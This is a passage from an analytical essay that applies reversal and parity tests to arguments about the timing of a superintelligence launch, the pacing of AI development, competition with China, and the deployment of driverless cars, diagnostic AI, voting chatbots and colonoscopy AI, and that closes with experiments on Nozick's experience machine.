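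A person can have good reasons for giving the two societies different advice. People who expect to live for centuries will have made plans and commitments that depend on it, so losing those years could hurt them more than never having had them. They also know from experience what such long lives are like, whereas the first society has only a forecast. The tester can deal with the second difference by asking the person to assume that the forecast is certain.

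Omission bias could also affect the answers, since the first society has to act to get the gamble and the second has to act to avoid it. To check, the tester can say that the second society's AI will shut down tonight unless somebody renews its licence. If the person now lets it shut down, they probably chose to keep it running before because they were reluctant to act rather than because they were attached to long lives.

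Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately. He treats this as a sign that extra years matter less to people who already expect to live a long time. One way to model this is to value a life of *L* years at *L*^0.74, which is in line with what health economists have measured. The condition for launching then becomes

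(1 − *x*) × 1,400^0.74 > 40^0.74

which lowers the threshold only from 97% to about 93%. To reject a 10% risk on these grounds alone, someone would have to value the extra 1,360 years at less than a ninth of the value of the first 40.

Refusing the coin flip could also be status quo bias. A tester could ask someone to imagine that they have 80 years left and must choose between keeping 40 for certain and flipping a coin to either keep all 80 or die now. If they would flip the coin to keep 80 years but not to gain them, the declining value of extra years doesn't explain their refusal.

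Some people think that about 70 years is a full life and that living much longer adds little. Bostrom suspects they believe this because old age now usually brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is good evidence that very old people still want to live, but it doesn't show much about whether they would want another thousand years. The two societies are a more direct test. Anyone who thinks 70 years is enough should tell the second society that it would lose little by shutting down its AI.

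### Is Bostrom too fond of progress?

To check a supporter of the launch for progress bias, suppose people have known for centuries about a plant whose spores could be released into the air. The spores would either give everyone 1,400 years of life or kill everyone, with the same odds as the AI. By Bostrom's formula, people should release the spores whenever they should launch the AI. A supporter who would launch the AI but not release the spores has a reason that isn't in the formula, and that reason may be enthusiasm for technology.

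Progress bias could also affect the numbers that go into the formula. In many of his models, Bostrom assumes that a year of life after a successful launch would be twice as good as a year now, and he describes the future as "teeming with marvels". A supporter who accepts this should say what would make life better and what people might lose, such as the purpose many find in work that superintelligence would take over.

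This assumption matters a great deal. Suppose that people discount the future by 3% a year, safety research cuts the risk by 5% a year, and life after the launch is twice as good. Under Bostrom's formulas, it is then best to launch immediately if the chance of killing everyone is below 37%. If doctors cured ageing before the launch, so that superintelligence would not extend lives any further, it would still be best to launch immediately at any risk below 19%, purely because life would be better.

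The fall from 37% to 19% is also evidence in Bostrom's favour. He thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years to launch superintelligence if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years. If his concern for the dying were only an excuse for building superintelligence, curing ageing by other means would not change his conclusion.

Critics complained that he never estimated how likely such a breakthrough is and never mentioned freezing people's bodies or brains in the hope of reviving them later. He replied that progress in either field would make the best delay longer, but that longevity medicine has advanced slowly and hardly anyone signs up to be frozen. The critics have a point, because 40 years is the right baseline only if nothing else extends people's lives. A 30-year-old who expects doctors to cure ageing within a few decades has much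 less to gain from a quick launch.

### Future generations

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls accelerationism abhorrent under present circumstances and attacks Bostrom for considering only people alive today. Bostrom's earlier work helped found longtermism, the view that the welfare of the enormous number of people who may live in the future is a moral priority. In the new paper, Bostrom cites his 2003 finding that even very long delays can be best if future people count and waiting lowers the risk of extinction.

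In reply to similar criticism from other readers, Bostrom said he doesn't hold the person-affecting view all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a better view, and that working out what each part implies is worthwhile. He also argued that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to giving equal weight to everyone who might ever live. A critic correctly answered that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether humanity goes extinct. This difference has a large effect on the result.

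One reader measured this effect by supposing that people would sacrifice 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% of its current value each year, the best delay for people alive today is 8.8 years, which gives them a life expectancy of 774 years. If they accept 696 years instead, they can wait about 22 years, and the risk at launch falls from 32% to 16%. A modest concern for future people therefore more than doubles the delay, because life expectancy falls slowly at first as the delay passes the optimum.

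The EA Forum post *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* defends acceleration from this objection by arguing that AI threatens only the eight billion people now alive, not the possibility of a vast future population. On this view, one should weigh the risk to those people against the lives AI could save. But if AI killed everyone, no more humans would be born, so the argument works only if whatever came after humanity, such as a civilisation of AIs, would be about as valuable as the human future it replaced. Hanson and Carlsmith disagree about the values of future AIs, and the post's conclusion is much less plausible if Carlsmith's worries are justified.

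Another reader used a form of parity check. Bostrom says that *x* can stand for the expected share of the population that a launch would kill. The simple model therefore treats a 97% chance of killing everyone as equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the second horrifying, and anyone who cares about future generations should think the first is even worse, because it would probably leave no survivors to have children.

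Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy, not that the risk is acceptable. This is fair, but the reader pointed out that the same comparison applies to the risk at launch in the later models. A launch at a 32% risk would be equivalent to killing about a third of humanity for the benefit of the rest.

He also argued that killing people at random may be morally different from allowing technological progress to continue. But the paper is about when to launch, and launching a system that might kill everyone is an action. He can describe it as allowing progress to continue only if he treats the launch as something that will happen unless somebody stops it. Supporters of acceleration can't rely on that description while also criticising their opponents for favouring whatever happens by default.

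### Whose decision is it?

Häggström also objects that Bostrom counts people's well-being but largely ignores their other preferences. He suspects that most ordinary people wouldn't accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000. A survey could test this. If he is right, their answer might still reflect status quo bias, so the survey should also ask them about the society where people already live to 1,400.

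Bostrom takes into account that people care about others. Grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, but younger people may want an earlier one for their parents' sake, and he thinks the two effects might roughly cancel out. Häggström points out that this leaves out people who care about descendants who haven't been born yet.

Häggström's most important objection is that a launch should have the consent of a solid majority of people on Earth. He doesn't require unanimity, since that would amount to a ban. The surgery analogy strengthens his objection, because a patient can normally refuse an operation. Superintelligence would be one operation on billions of patients whose interests conflict. Bostrom says that old, ill or poor people should generally prefer an earlier launch than young and comfortable people. He suggests that giving priority to the worst off would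 favour moving faster, but this doesn't give anyone the right to decide for the rest.

A supporter of acceleration could ask why a launch needs consent when a delay doesn't, even though people will die during the delay. Häggström could reply that people need permission to impose a new danger on others, but not to leave an existing one in place. That is a claim about rights, so the reversal test can't settle it. Bostrom says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Anyone who uses that analysis to justify a launch would still need to answer Häggström's objection.

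### Opposing a slowdown without asking for more speed

Many people who argue against slowing AI down don't say whether they want it to go faster. Two weeks after Amodei called for a slowdown, TIME published *The Case Against Pacing the AI Frontier* (2026) by Ravi Kumar S, chief executive of the IT services company Cognizant. Someone can oppose pacing because they want faster progress or because they like the present speed, so a tester should ask Kumar S whether he would welcome further acceleration. If he would, he passes the reversal test on pace. If not, he should explain why today's speed is best or say that, like Zuckerberg and Huang, he objects to anyone controlling the speed.

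Kumar S has been clearer about a different parameter, "conversion speed", or how quickly businesses turn AI capacity into results. In *Closing gap between AI infrastructure investments and business value realization*, he argues that this is what matters now, and he plainly wants it to increase. But someone can want businesses to make better use of AI without wanting more capable models to arrive sooner. Slower frontier progress might even help businesses use AI better, because they wouldn't have to redesign their work around a new model every few months.

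A paired case can separate these two aims. In one future, the best models stay the same for a year while thousands of companies learn to use them well. In the other, models improve rapidly while companies use them no better than before. Someone who mainly cares about conversion speed should prefer the first future and would need another reason to oppose a one-year slowdown. One possible reason is wolajacy's worry that investors would leave. Another is that current models may be too unreliable for the work companies want to give them.

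People on the other side can also be unclear about speed. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thezvi reports that Dean Ball, who signed the pacing letter, says most signatories he knows want a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate". They expect AI progress to accelerate and want to limit how much it does. An opponent of pacing who is happy with today's speed may therefore want slower progress than Ball does. Before running the test, both sides should say what speed they want as well as whether they support pacing.

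### The argument from competition with China

TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that President Trump fears a slowdown would help China, and that he says the United States is ahead on AI and he wants "to keep it that way". Open Magazine's *AI’s Brake War* (2026) reports that he has also warned that tighter safety rules could give China an advantage.

The parameter in this argument is the American lead, not the pace of AI. If Trump wants a larger lead, he is asking for a change, so he passes the reversal test and has a reason to want faster American progress. If he only wants to stay ahead, he has a reason to keep China from overtaking the US, but no reason to prefer today's pace to a slower one that both countries share.

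Suppose American models are 5 points ahead and both countries advance by 10 points a year. China is six months behind. If both slow to 5 points a year, the gap is still 5 points, but China is a year behind. An equal slowdown would therefore double the American lead in time. A tester can ask someone who makes Trump's argument whether they would accept such a slowdown if China could not cheat. If they wouldn't, competition with China isn't their only reason for opposing one.

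The United States could keep its lead even if it slowed down alone, provided the slowdown was short enough. Bostrom describes how a leading developer could use part of its lead for extra safety work, though he notes that the leading developers are now only months apart. Lifland thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China. Competition is therefore a strong argument against a long American slowdown that China doesn't join, but a weak one against a short or joint slowdown.

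Amodei shares the worry about authoritarian states, yet he wants to slow down. He and Trump disagree partly about how much time the United States can spare and how dangerous it would be to go too fast. Trump also said that "whoever wins AI, wins". That is true only if the winner can control what it has built, because it won't matter which country launched a superintelligence that kills everyone.

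The parity check raises another problem, because a Chinese official could use the same argument to justify speeding up. Each government may be acting sensibly given what it expects the other to do, but together they could produce a race that leaves both worse off. John Strand, who owns a security company, told TechRadar that slowing down works only if each side believes the other will do the same.

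Suppose the outcomes have these values for the United States:

| | China slows down | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States slows down** | 10 | 0 |
| **The United States races** | 7 | 4 |

If *p* is the chance that China will slow down, slowing down is worth 10*p* to the United States and racing is worth 7*p* + 4(1 − *p*). Slowing down is better when *p* is above 4/7, or about 57%. With these numbers, the argument from competition supports racing only while China seems unlikely to slow down. An agreement that let inspectors check the largest data centres in both countries could raise *p*.

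The result changes if a country would rather win the race alone than have both slow down. If racing while China slows down is worth 12 instead of 7, the United States should race whatever China does. Someone who believes the winner will dominate the world may accept the higher number, but someone who expects a country that wins by rushing to lose control of its AI will not.

China has shown little sign so far that it would cooperate. Beijing dismissed the September calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". But it was responding to proposals from American executives, including an essay in which Amodei called a Chinese lead a grave danger to the world. Its reaction is weak evidence of how it would respond to an American government that offered to slow down too.

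## Testing arguments about deployment

Arguments about deployment are easier to check than arguments about the pace of AI, which rest largely on forecasts because nobody has yet built a superintelligence. People have used some AI systems for years, and researchers can count how often those systems crash a car, miss a disease or give a voter the wrong date.

### The crash record of driverless cars

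Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, has run driverless taxis for the public in Phoenix since 2020. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo publishes how often they crash and estimates how often human drivers would have crashed over the same distance in the same areas.

| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human injury crashes per million miles | Difference |
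|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All areas | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The gap is wider for crashes that kill or seriously injure someone. Waymo's figures imply that its cars had 3 of these, where human drivers would have had 58. Luck may have played a part in such a small number, but even nine crashes would have been 84% fewer than human drivers would have had.

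Waymo has to make several adjustments to compare its crash rate with that of human drivers. Its own crash data come from reports it must file with federal regulators, whoever was at fault, while the data on human drivers come from police reports. It leaves out human driving on freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Human drivers also fail to report about 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo raises their rate to compensate. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

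The comparison still has limits. None of these areas gets much snow. Waymo can't adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. The comparison also covers all human drivers, including those who are drunk or half asleep, so it doesn't show how the cars would compare with a sober taxi driver. According to analysts cited by Quartz (2026), the cars also travel only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped.

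The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group, checked Waymo's crash record for 2021 to 2024. Its researchers read the crash reports and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, 68% below human drivers' rate. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

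The results varied between cities. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's overall crash rate was 4% higher than the human rate, and in San Francisco it was only 35% lower. San Francisco is one of Waymo's best cities when measured by the company's own method. The two results for San Francisco may differ partly because Waymo compares its cars with human driving in the most crash-prone parts of the city, and partly because IIHS also counted crashes in which nobody was hurt.

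### Should San Francisco bring back human drivers?

In 2025, Boston city councillors proposed requiring a human safety operator in every driverless car, and the Teamsters union, which represents many professional drivers, supported the proposal. It would in effect ban driverless taxis in Boston. To run the reversal test, a tester can use the share of taxi journeys made without a driver as the parameter and ask a supporter whether San Francisco, which already has driverless taxis, should replace them with taxis driven by people.

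The miles Waymo drove in San Francisco would have produced about 500 more injury crashes at the human crash rate. Supporters of requiring a human operator in Boston pass the test if they would also bring drivers back in San Francisco, but they then have to explain what would justify that many crashes. If they would leave San Francisco alone, they have to explain how Boston differs. Snow is a good answer because Waymo's record contains hardly any driving in it, but it justifies asking for a winter trial rather than a permanent operator.

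Several common objections fail this test. Turnbull (2026), in *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta*, calls basically anything unmanned "unnerving". Newcomers may feel that way, but their unease is no reason for San Francisco to accept more injuries, and it will probably fade as people get used to the cars. eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* (2025) reports that odd incidents fuel public concern despite the crash figures. Human drivers also do odd things every day, and hardly any of these make the news. The claim that a computer can't drive safely in city traffic also fails, at least for Waymo where it operates.

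The objection about jobs passes the test. Someone can consistently hold that driving work is worth protecting in both cities. They can also oppose both introducing driverless taxis in Boston and removing them from San Francisco, because the San Francisco drivers who lost work may already have found other jobs. Boston's drivers would still have to go through that transition. But the objector still has to weigh the jobs against the injuries and explain why a city shouldn't compensate the drivers instead.

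The argument about liability also passes the test. A cyclist hit by a human taxi driver usually knows whom to sue, but if the taxi is driverless, the fault may lie with the taxi company, the maker of a sensor or whoever wrote the software. This would be just as much of a problem in a city that had used driverless cars for ten years, so the argument doesn't depend on the cars being new. A law that made the operating company pay would solve the problem while giving up less than a ban would.

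The hardest objection concerns rare failures. Human drivers make mistakes separately, but one bad software update could reach every car in a fleet on the same night. At Waymo's present rates, a fleet driving a billion miles a year would have about 200 fewer serious crashes a year than human drivers would over the same distance. A fleet-wide failure that caused 2,000 serious crashes once in ten years would cancel that benefit. Nobody can rule out such a failure from the crash record, because the service has run for only about six years and on a much smaller scale. Anyone who makes this objection should be satisfied by measures that address it, such as sending each update to a few cars first.

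A human operator probably wouldn't fix even that problem. IIHS warns that people who supervise partly automated cars get bored, lose attention and trust the system too much. An operator in Boston would still have a job, but might be no better at staying alert.

IIHS also provides a good reason for caution that doesn't depend on Waymo being dangerous. Companies have to report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo discloses its driverless miles. In the years IIHS studied, Waymo's former competitor Cruise had 50 police-reportable crashes and Zoox had 10, but without their mileage, nobody outside those companies can tell whether that was a lot. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the paper behind the IIHS figures, adds that researchers can't keep reading crash reports by hand as fleets grow. A city could therefore reasonably admit Waymo and turn away a company that kept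 its mileage secret.

### Medical diagnosis

The evidence for using AI in diagnosis is less direct. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents act like a panel of doctors discussing a patient. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier paper on the system, describes the test, which turns 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step encounters. The doctor or AI starts with little information, chooses which questions to ask and which medical tests to order, and decides when to commit to a diagnosis.

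| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard published cases | 83% | 36% with reference materials, 22% without |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports these results and their limits. The physicians worked alone, and no specialist teams took part. The study measured whether the diagnosis was right and did not show whether patients would get better treatment or live longer.

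These objections, and the objection that the information came from written cases, concern differences between a simulation and a clinic. A real patient may forget a symptom, contradict themselves or hide how much they drink. Microsoft's test is more realistic than the multiple-choice exams that researchers usually give to medical AI. "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary", Dominic King of Microsoft AI says in KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). But somebody still had to examine each patient and write down what mattered before the AI could ask about it.

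The emergency cases are more typical, which partly addresses another objection, that journals publish cases because they are strange. On these cases, the AI could lose about two-fifths of its accuracy and still match the physicians' 47%. That margin is large, but the physicians might do better in a real hospital, where they can see the patient and call a colleague.

We can check for status quo bias by imagining a hospital where MAI-DxO has assessed emergency patients for ten years with good results. The managers propose replacing it with general physicians, who did better in a simulation but have never done this work in a hospital. A cautious person would first want a trial on real patients. If they would also want one before MAI-DxO replaces physicians, they are applying the same standard. If they would let the physicians start tomorrow but make the AI wait, their caution about the AI rests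 on something other than the difference between simulated and real patients.

Microsoft and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston plan a study in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent ones. Critics could say now what result would satisfy them. Someone whose only worry was that the system had been tested in a simulation should become less worried if it does well with these patients. Other objections could remain, for instance that the study won't show how relying on the system affects doctors' own skills.

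### Chatbots and voting

For some uses, the measurements support caution. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good arranged a test of seven chatbots on questions about how to vote. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (NPR, 2026) reports that in October, 14% of the answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

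A voter usually needs several facts, such as the deadline to register, the place to vote and the documents to bring. If a voter asks five questions and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one bad answer is

1 − (1 − 0.14)⁵ ≈ 53%

It is about 41% at ChatGPT's error rate and about 87% at Claude's. Not every error would stop someone from voting, but a wrong deadline could.

Anthropic objected that part of the test used its developer interface, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit replied that it got comparable results on the ordinary website. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's election answers, so these rates may be out of date.

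Caution about chatbots does well on the reversal test. Suppose people already got this information from chatbots, and somebody proposed sending them to their local election office's website instead. Most people would welcome the change, because the office sets or publishes the rules and looking them up is free. The nonprofit didn't measure how often election websites are wrong, but a rate near one in seven would be surprising.

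Novelty makes little difference either. If a county telephone line's staff gave bad answers to one caller in seven, voters would complain about them too. The evidence supports the narrow restriction that a chatbot should send people to the election office when they ask how to vote. It doesn't show that people should avoid chatbots for other purposes, or even for other political questions.

### When taking AI away doesn't restore what came before

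In reversing the question, we have so far assumed that a city or hospital could go back. San Francisco probably could, since many people there still know how to drive. But using a system sometimes changes its users. This path dependence can make the reversal test misleading.

For example, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) reports on four Polish clinics that introduced AI at the end of 2021. The AI marks possible growths on the screen while the doctor examines the bowel. The clinics still did some examinations without it, so the researchers could compare unaided examinations in the three months before AI arrived with those in the three months after. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer.

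| Examinations | Adenomas found in | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 226 of 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 145 of 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI | 186 of 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors had come to rely on the AI and looked less carefully without it.

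The study didn't randomly assign doctors to start using AI or carry on without it, so something else that changed at the same time could explain the fall. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the clinics did 795 colonoscopies in the three months before AI was introduced and 1,382 in the three months after. Tired or hurried doctors might have missed more. The patients may also have differed in ways the study couldn't adjust for.

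The detection rate with AI gives some support to the critics. Most randomised trials have found that AI helps doctors find more adenomas, but in this study doctors found slightly fewer with AI than they had found alone a few months earlier. The difference is small enough to be chance, but we would also expect it if heavier workloads or different patients had lowered all the later rates. The study is a good reason to look for lost skills elsewhere, though it provides only weak evidence of how large the loss is.

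Suppose, though, that AI caused all these differences. Let *U* be the detection rate of doctors who have never used it, *A* the rate with AI, and *W* the rate once somebody takes it away. Introducing AI makes things worse if *A* is less than *U*, and withdrawing it makes things worse if *W* is less than *A*. Both are true when

*W* < *A* < *U*

On the Polish figures, a clinic manager could oppose introducing the AI, because the rate would fall from 28.4% to 25.3%, and also oppose withdrawing it from clinics that have it, because the rate would fall further, to 22.4%. Under the reversal test, this manager would be suspected of status quo bias, but both positions are right.

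A tester can avoid the mistake by also asking whether it would have been better if the clinics had never started using the AI. A manager who opposes introducing the AI because of lost skill should say yes. If they say no, but still say that no other clinic should start, lost skill doesn't explain their answers.

How long the loss of skill lasts also matters. If doctors recover after a few months of practice, withdrawing AI does only temporary harm. But if a hospital trained its new doctors entirely with AI, it might have nobody left who could teach the unaided method, and going back would be much harder.

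### Dependence on Chinese models

Companies can also become dependent on a system. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies that use Chinese AI models with downloadable weights, which let a company run and modify its own copy. The chairs found that companies such as Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor choose these models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), the chairs called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years.

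The chairs want Chinese models to do a smaller share of work, so they pass the reversal test on that share. They recommend keeping the models out of federal contracts and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models as an alternative. The test is harder to pass for a company that wouldn't install a Chinese model today but won't replace the one it has. Its managers may be used to the model. They may also have built products around it that they would have to adapt and retest. A tester can ask what replacing the model would cost, and whether the managers would choose it again if they were starting over.

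The warning about removal supports acting early only if the models are dangerous. Replacing an American model would also take time, so by the parity check the difficulty of removal can't be the whole objection. The chairs need their security claim to distinguish the Chinese models from American ones. If that claim is right, slow removal makes the danger worse, because a company that finds a hidden fault and needs three years to replace the model will spend those years exposed to the fault or relying on whatever temporary repair it can manage.

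### Learning by use

The option-value argument for delay assumes that people learn something while they wait. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, doubts that they always do. Laboratory tests can't show how chatbots will affect schools, for example, because that depends on how millions of pupils and teachers respond. Gans (2024) argues in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* that being able to learn about a harm only through use generally favours faster adoption.

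His model has two periods. In each, a regulator chooses how widely people will use an AI system. Full use brings a benefit *b* per period, but if the system is harmful it also does damage *d*, which is larger than *b*. The regulator initially believes the system is harmful with probability *μ*. The more people use it in the first period, the more likely any harm is to come to light.

Take first a system that the regulator can withdraw. With full use in the first period, the expected result is *b* − *μd*, and the regulator learns for certain whether the system is harmful. If it is, the regulator withdraws it, and if it isn't, people enjoy the benefit again in the second period. When the second period counts for a fraction *δ* of the first, full use is worthwhile if

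*b* − *μd* + *δ*(1 − *μ*)*b* > 0

which is true when *μ* is less than (1 + *δ*)*b*/(*d* + *δb*). (The January 2024 draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, but the plus sign follows from the payoffs it gives.)

If *b* is 1, *d* is 4 and *δ* is 0.9, a regulator who can't learn from the system's use should allow it only when the chance of harm is below 25%. With learning, the limit rises to about 39%, because the regulator may accept an expected loss in the first period to find out whether the system is safe.

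The answer changes when the regulator can't reduce use in the second period. Early use still reveals harm, but the harm from that use then continues. With the same numbers, the model gives the following choices for the first period.

| Chance of harm | If nobody can learn | Learning by use, reversible | Learning by use, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Full use | Full use | About 69% of full use |
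| 27% | No use | Full use | About 45% |
| 35% | No use | Full use | No use |
| 45% | No use | No use | No use |

When a deployment is irreversible, someone optimistic about the system should hold back a little, and someone mildly pessimistic about it should try it on a limited scale.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) reach the more cautious conclusion that adoption should begin slowly and speed up later. Gans explains that in their model people learn about harm over time, whether or not anybody uses the technology. Each conclusion follows from its own assumptions. A tester should therefore ask a supporter of delay how people would learn about the harm without using the system, and ask a supporter of rapid use who would notice the harm and whether they could stop it.

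The conditions for learning by use are mostly good for driverless cars, since a city can withdraw a permit and crashes are easy to see. But Gans's result depends on somebody detecting the harm, and IIHS doubts that the present reporting system could keep track of much larger fleets. Suppose regulators in the example would notice a harmful system only half the time. At a 35% chance of harm, the expected result of full use then falls from a gain of about 0.19 to a loss of about 0.29. A company that asks to expand so that everyone can learn from it should therefore publish its mileage.

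AI-assisted colonoscopy is closer to the irreversible case if it causes doctors to lose skills they can't easily regain. Laboratory tests of the software could hardly have revealed this, since the possible harm was to the doctors, and it was noticed only because the Polish clinics kept doing some examinations without AI. Hospitals could likewise diagnose some patients without MAI-DxO. Gans (2024), in *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, accepts that the unintended effects of AI will probably be hard to reverse, and recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that a regulator either release a system immediately or run a limited trial first, then use the results to decide whether to release or withdraw it.

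Chinese models fall between the two cases because companies can remove them, but only slowly. The House chairs propose excluding them from sensitive work while other companies go on using them, which resembles the partial use that is optimal in the model for an irreversible technology.

In the voting case, a company can correct its chatbot within days, but nobody can give a vote back to someone who missed a deadline. Withdrawing a system limits future harm but doesn't repair harm already done, so a supporter of learning by use should also say who will bear the losses. One answer is to make the company pay for them. In another model, Gans finds that liability after the fact works better than restrictions in advance in many situations. Liability suits a taxi company that injures a cyclist better than a chatbot company that causes someone to miss a vote, because a court can put a price on a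 broken leg much more easily than on a lost vote.

Gans's argument is about harms such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, which society would survive and could learn from. It is not a reason to launch a superintelligence to find out whether it is safe, because if the launch killed everyone, no one would be left to use what it revealed.

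## How much a test result proves

A Boston councillor who wants a human operator in every driverless taxi, but wouldn't bring drivers back to San Francisco, may have a good reason for treating the cities differently that never came up in the conversation. To judge how strongly such an answer suggests status quo bias, a tester needs to know how often reversal questions detect the bias in real people who have it, and how often people without it would answer the same way.

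### The experience machine

Researchers have repeatedly tried a reversal question in a debate about happiness. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted while they floated in a tank. Most people say they wouldn't plug in. Many philosophers thought this refuted *hedonism*, the view that only pleasure makes a life good for the person living it, because life in the machine would be more pleasant but less real.

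People who refuse to enter an experience machine may simply be attached to the life they have. In 2010 Felipe De Brigard tested this by telling students they were already in one and asking whether they wanted to unplug. He gave each version of the story to 24 students. The Chronicle of Higher Education reports the results.

| What students read about their real life | Wanted to unplug |
|---|---|
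| Nothing | 54% |
| They were in a maximum-security prison | 13% |
| They were a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |

De Brigard didn't put Nozick's original question to a comparison group. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, put it to 79 other students, and 84% chose reality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* contrasts the usual large majority for reality with De Brigard's 13%, but that figure comes from the prison version, which gave people an obvious reason to stay in the machine. The 54% is a fairer comparison, and it suggests making the machine the status quo cut support for reality by about 30 percentage points. The size of the drop is very uncertain because the 54% comes from only 24 students. Allowing for sampling error alone, the true figure could be anywhere from about 34% to 74%.

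De Brigard's story also replaces one bias with another, because status quo bias now favors the machine. Weijers tried to remove the bias in both directions with a story about a stranger, Boris, who learns that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and that nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. When asked what would be best for Boris himself, 54.5% of respondents chose the machine, compared with 16% for Nozick's original story. In *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) divides this gap of roughly 40 points into three parts.

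| Change to the story | Extra support for the machine |
|---|---|
| Removing distracting details from Nozick's version | 16 points |
| Choosing for a stranger instead of oneself | 12 points |
| Splitting the stranger's past between machine and reality | 12 points |

Only the last change deals directly with the status quo, although choosing for a stranger may also weaken people's attachment to their own lives. Someone who compared only the first and last versions might have attributed the entire gap to status quo bias.

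The philosopher Basil Smith argued that relationships, rather than status quo bias, could account for much of De Brigard's result, because a person who leaves the machine loses everyone they thought they knew. In a later experiment by Weijers, 42% of 140 Americans said they would accept a permanent place in a machine. Another 101 people were told that all their friends and family had already accepted places in separate machines and would never be in contact with them again. Of these, 68% said they would accept. Losing their relationships shifted people's answers by 26 percentage points, about twice as much as the change to Boris's past did. Wanting to stay with particular people is not obviously a bias, and it is close to what Cohen defended when he said he would keep Michelangelo's David.

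According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of those who rejected the machine in Weijers's test of Nozick's version ignored one of the scenario's conditions, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. Philosophers do this about as often as other people, and their answers to different versions are only slightly more consistent. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) still thinks that psychological biases, including risk aversion as well as status quo bias, explain much of the reluctance to plug in.

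*Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland 2017) found evidence that people value reality. Rowland told 81 people that Boris would be equally happy either way, and 73 of them chose the real life. The majority who chose the machine in Weijers's version may therefore have valued reality too, but valued the extra pleasure more. Rowland didn't let people answer that the two lives were equally good, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a serious mistake. But when asked to explain their choices, only one of the 73 said it made no difference. A better objection is that Boris would be no less happy in the real life, so even someone who was almost sure that only pleasure matters might choose it in case they were wrong. Rowland's result shows that people give reality some weight, but it doesn't show how much.

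These experiments swap the status quo and the alternative instead of moving a parameter up or down, so they are most relevant to questions that make the same swap, such as whether San Francisco should bring back human drivers. They suggest that such questions can reveal attachment to the status quo, but that other details of the story can easily change the answers as much.

### Replications and real money

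Samuelson and Zeckhauser's 1988 questionnaire has held up fairly well. In *Revisiting the status quo bias*, Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021) asked 311 Americans two of its questions and, a year later, asked 316 Americans four of its questions. They registered their plans in advance and made participants identify the current arrangement before answering.

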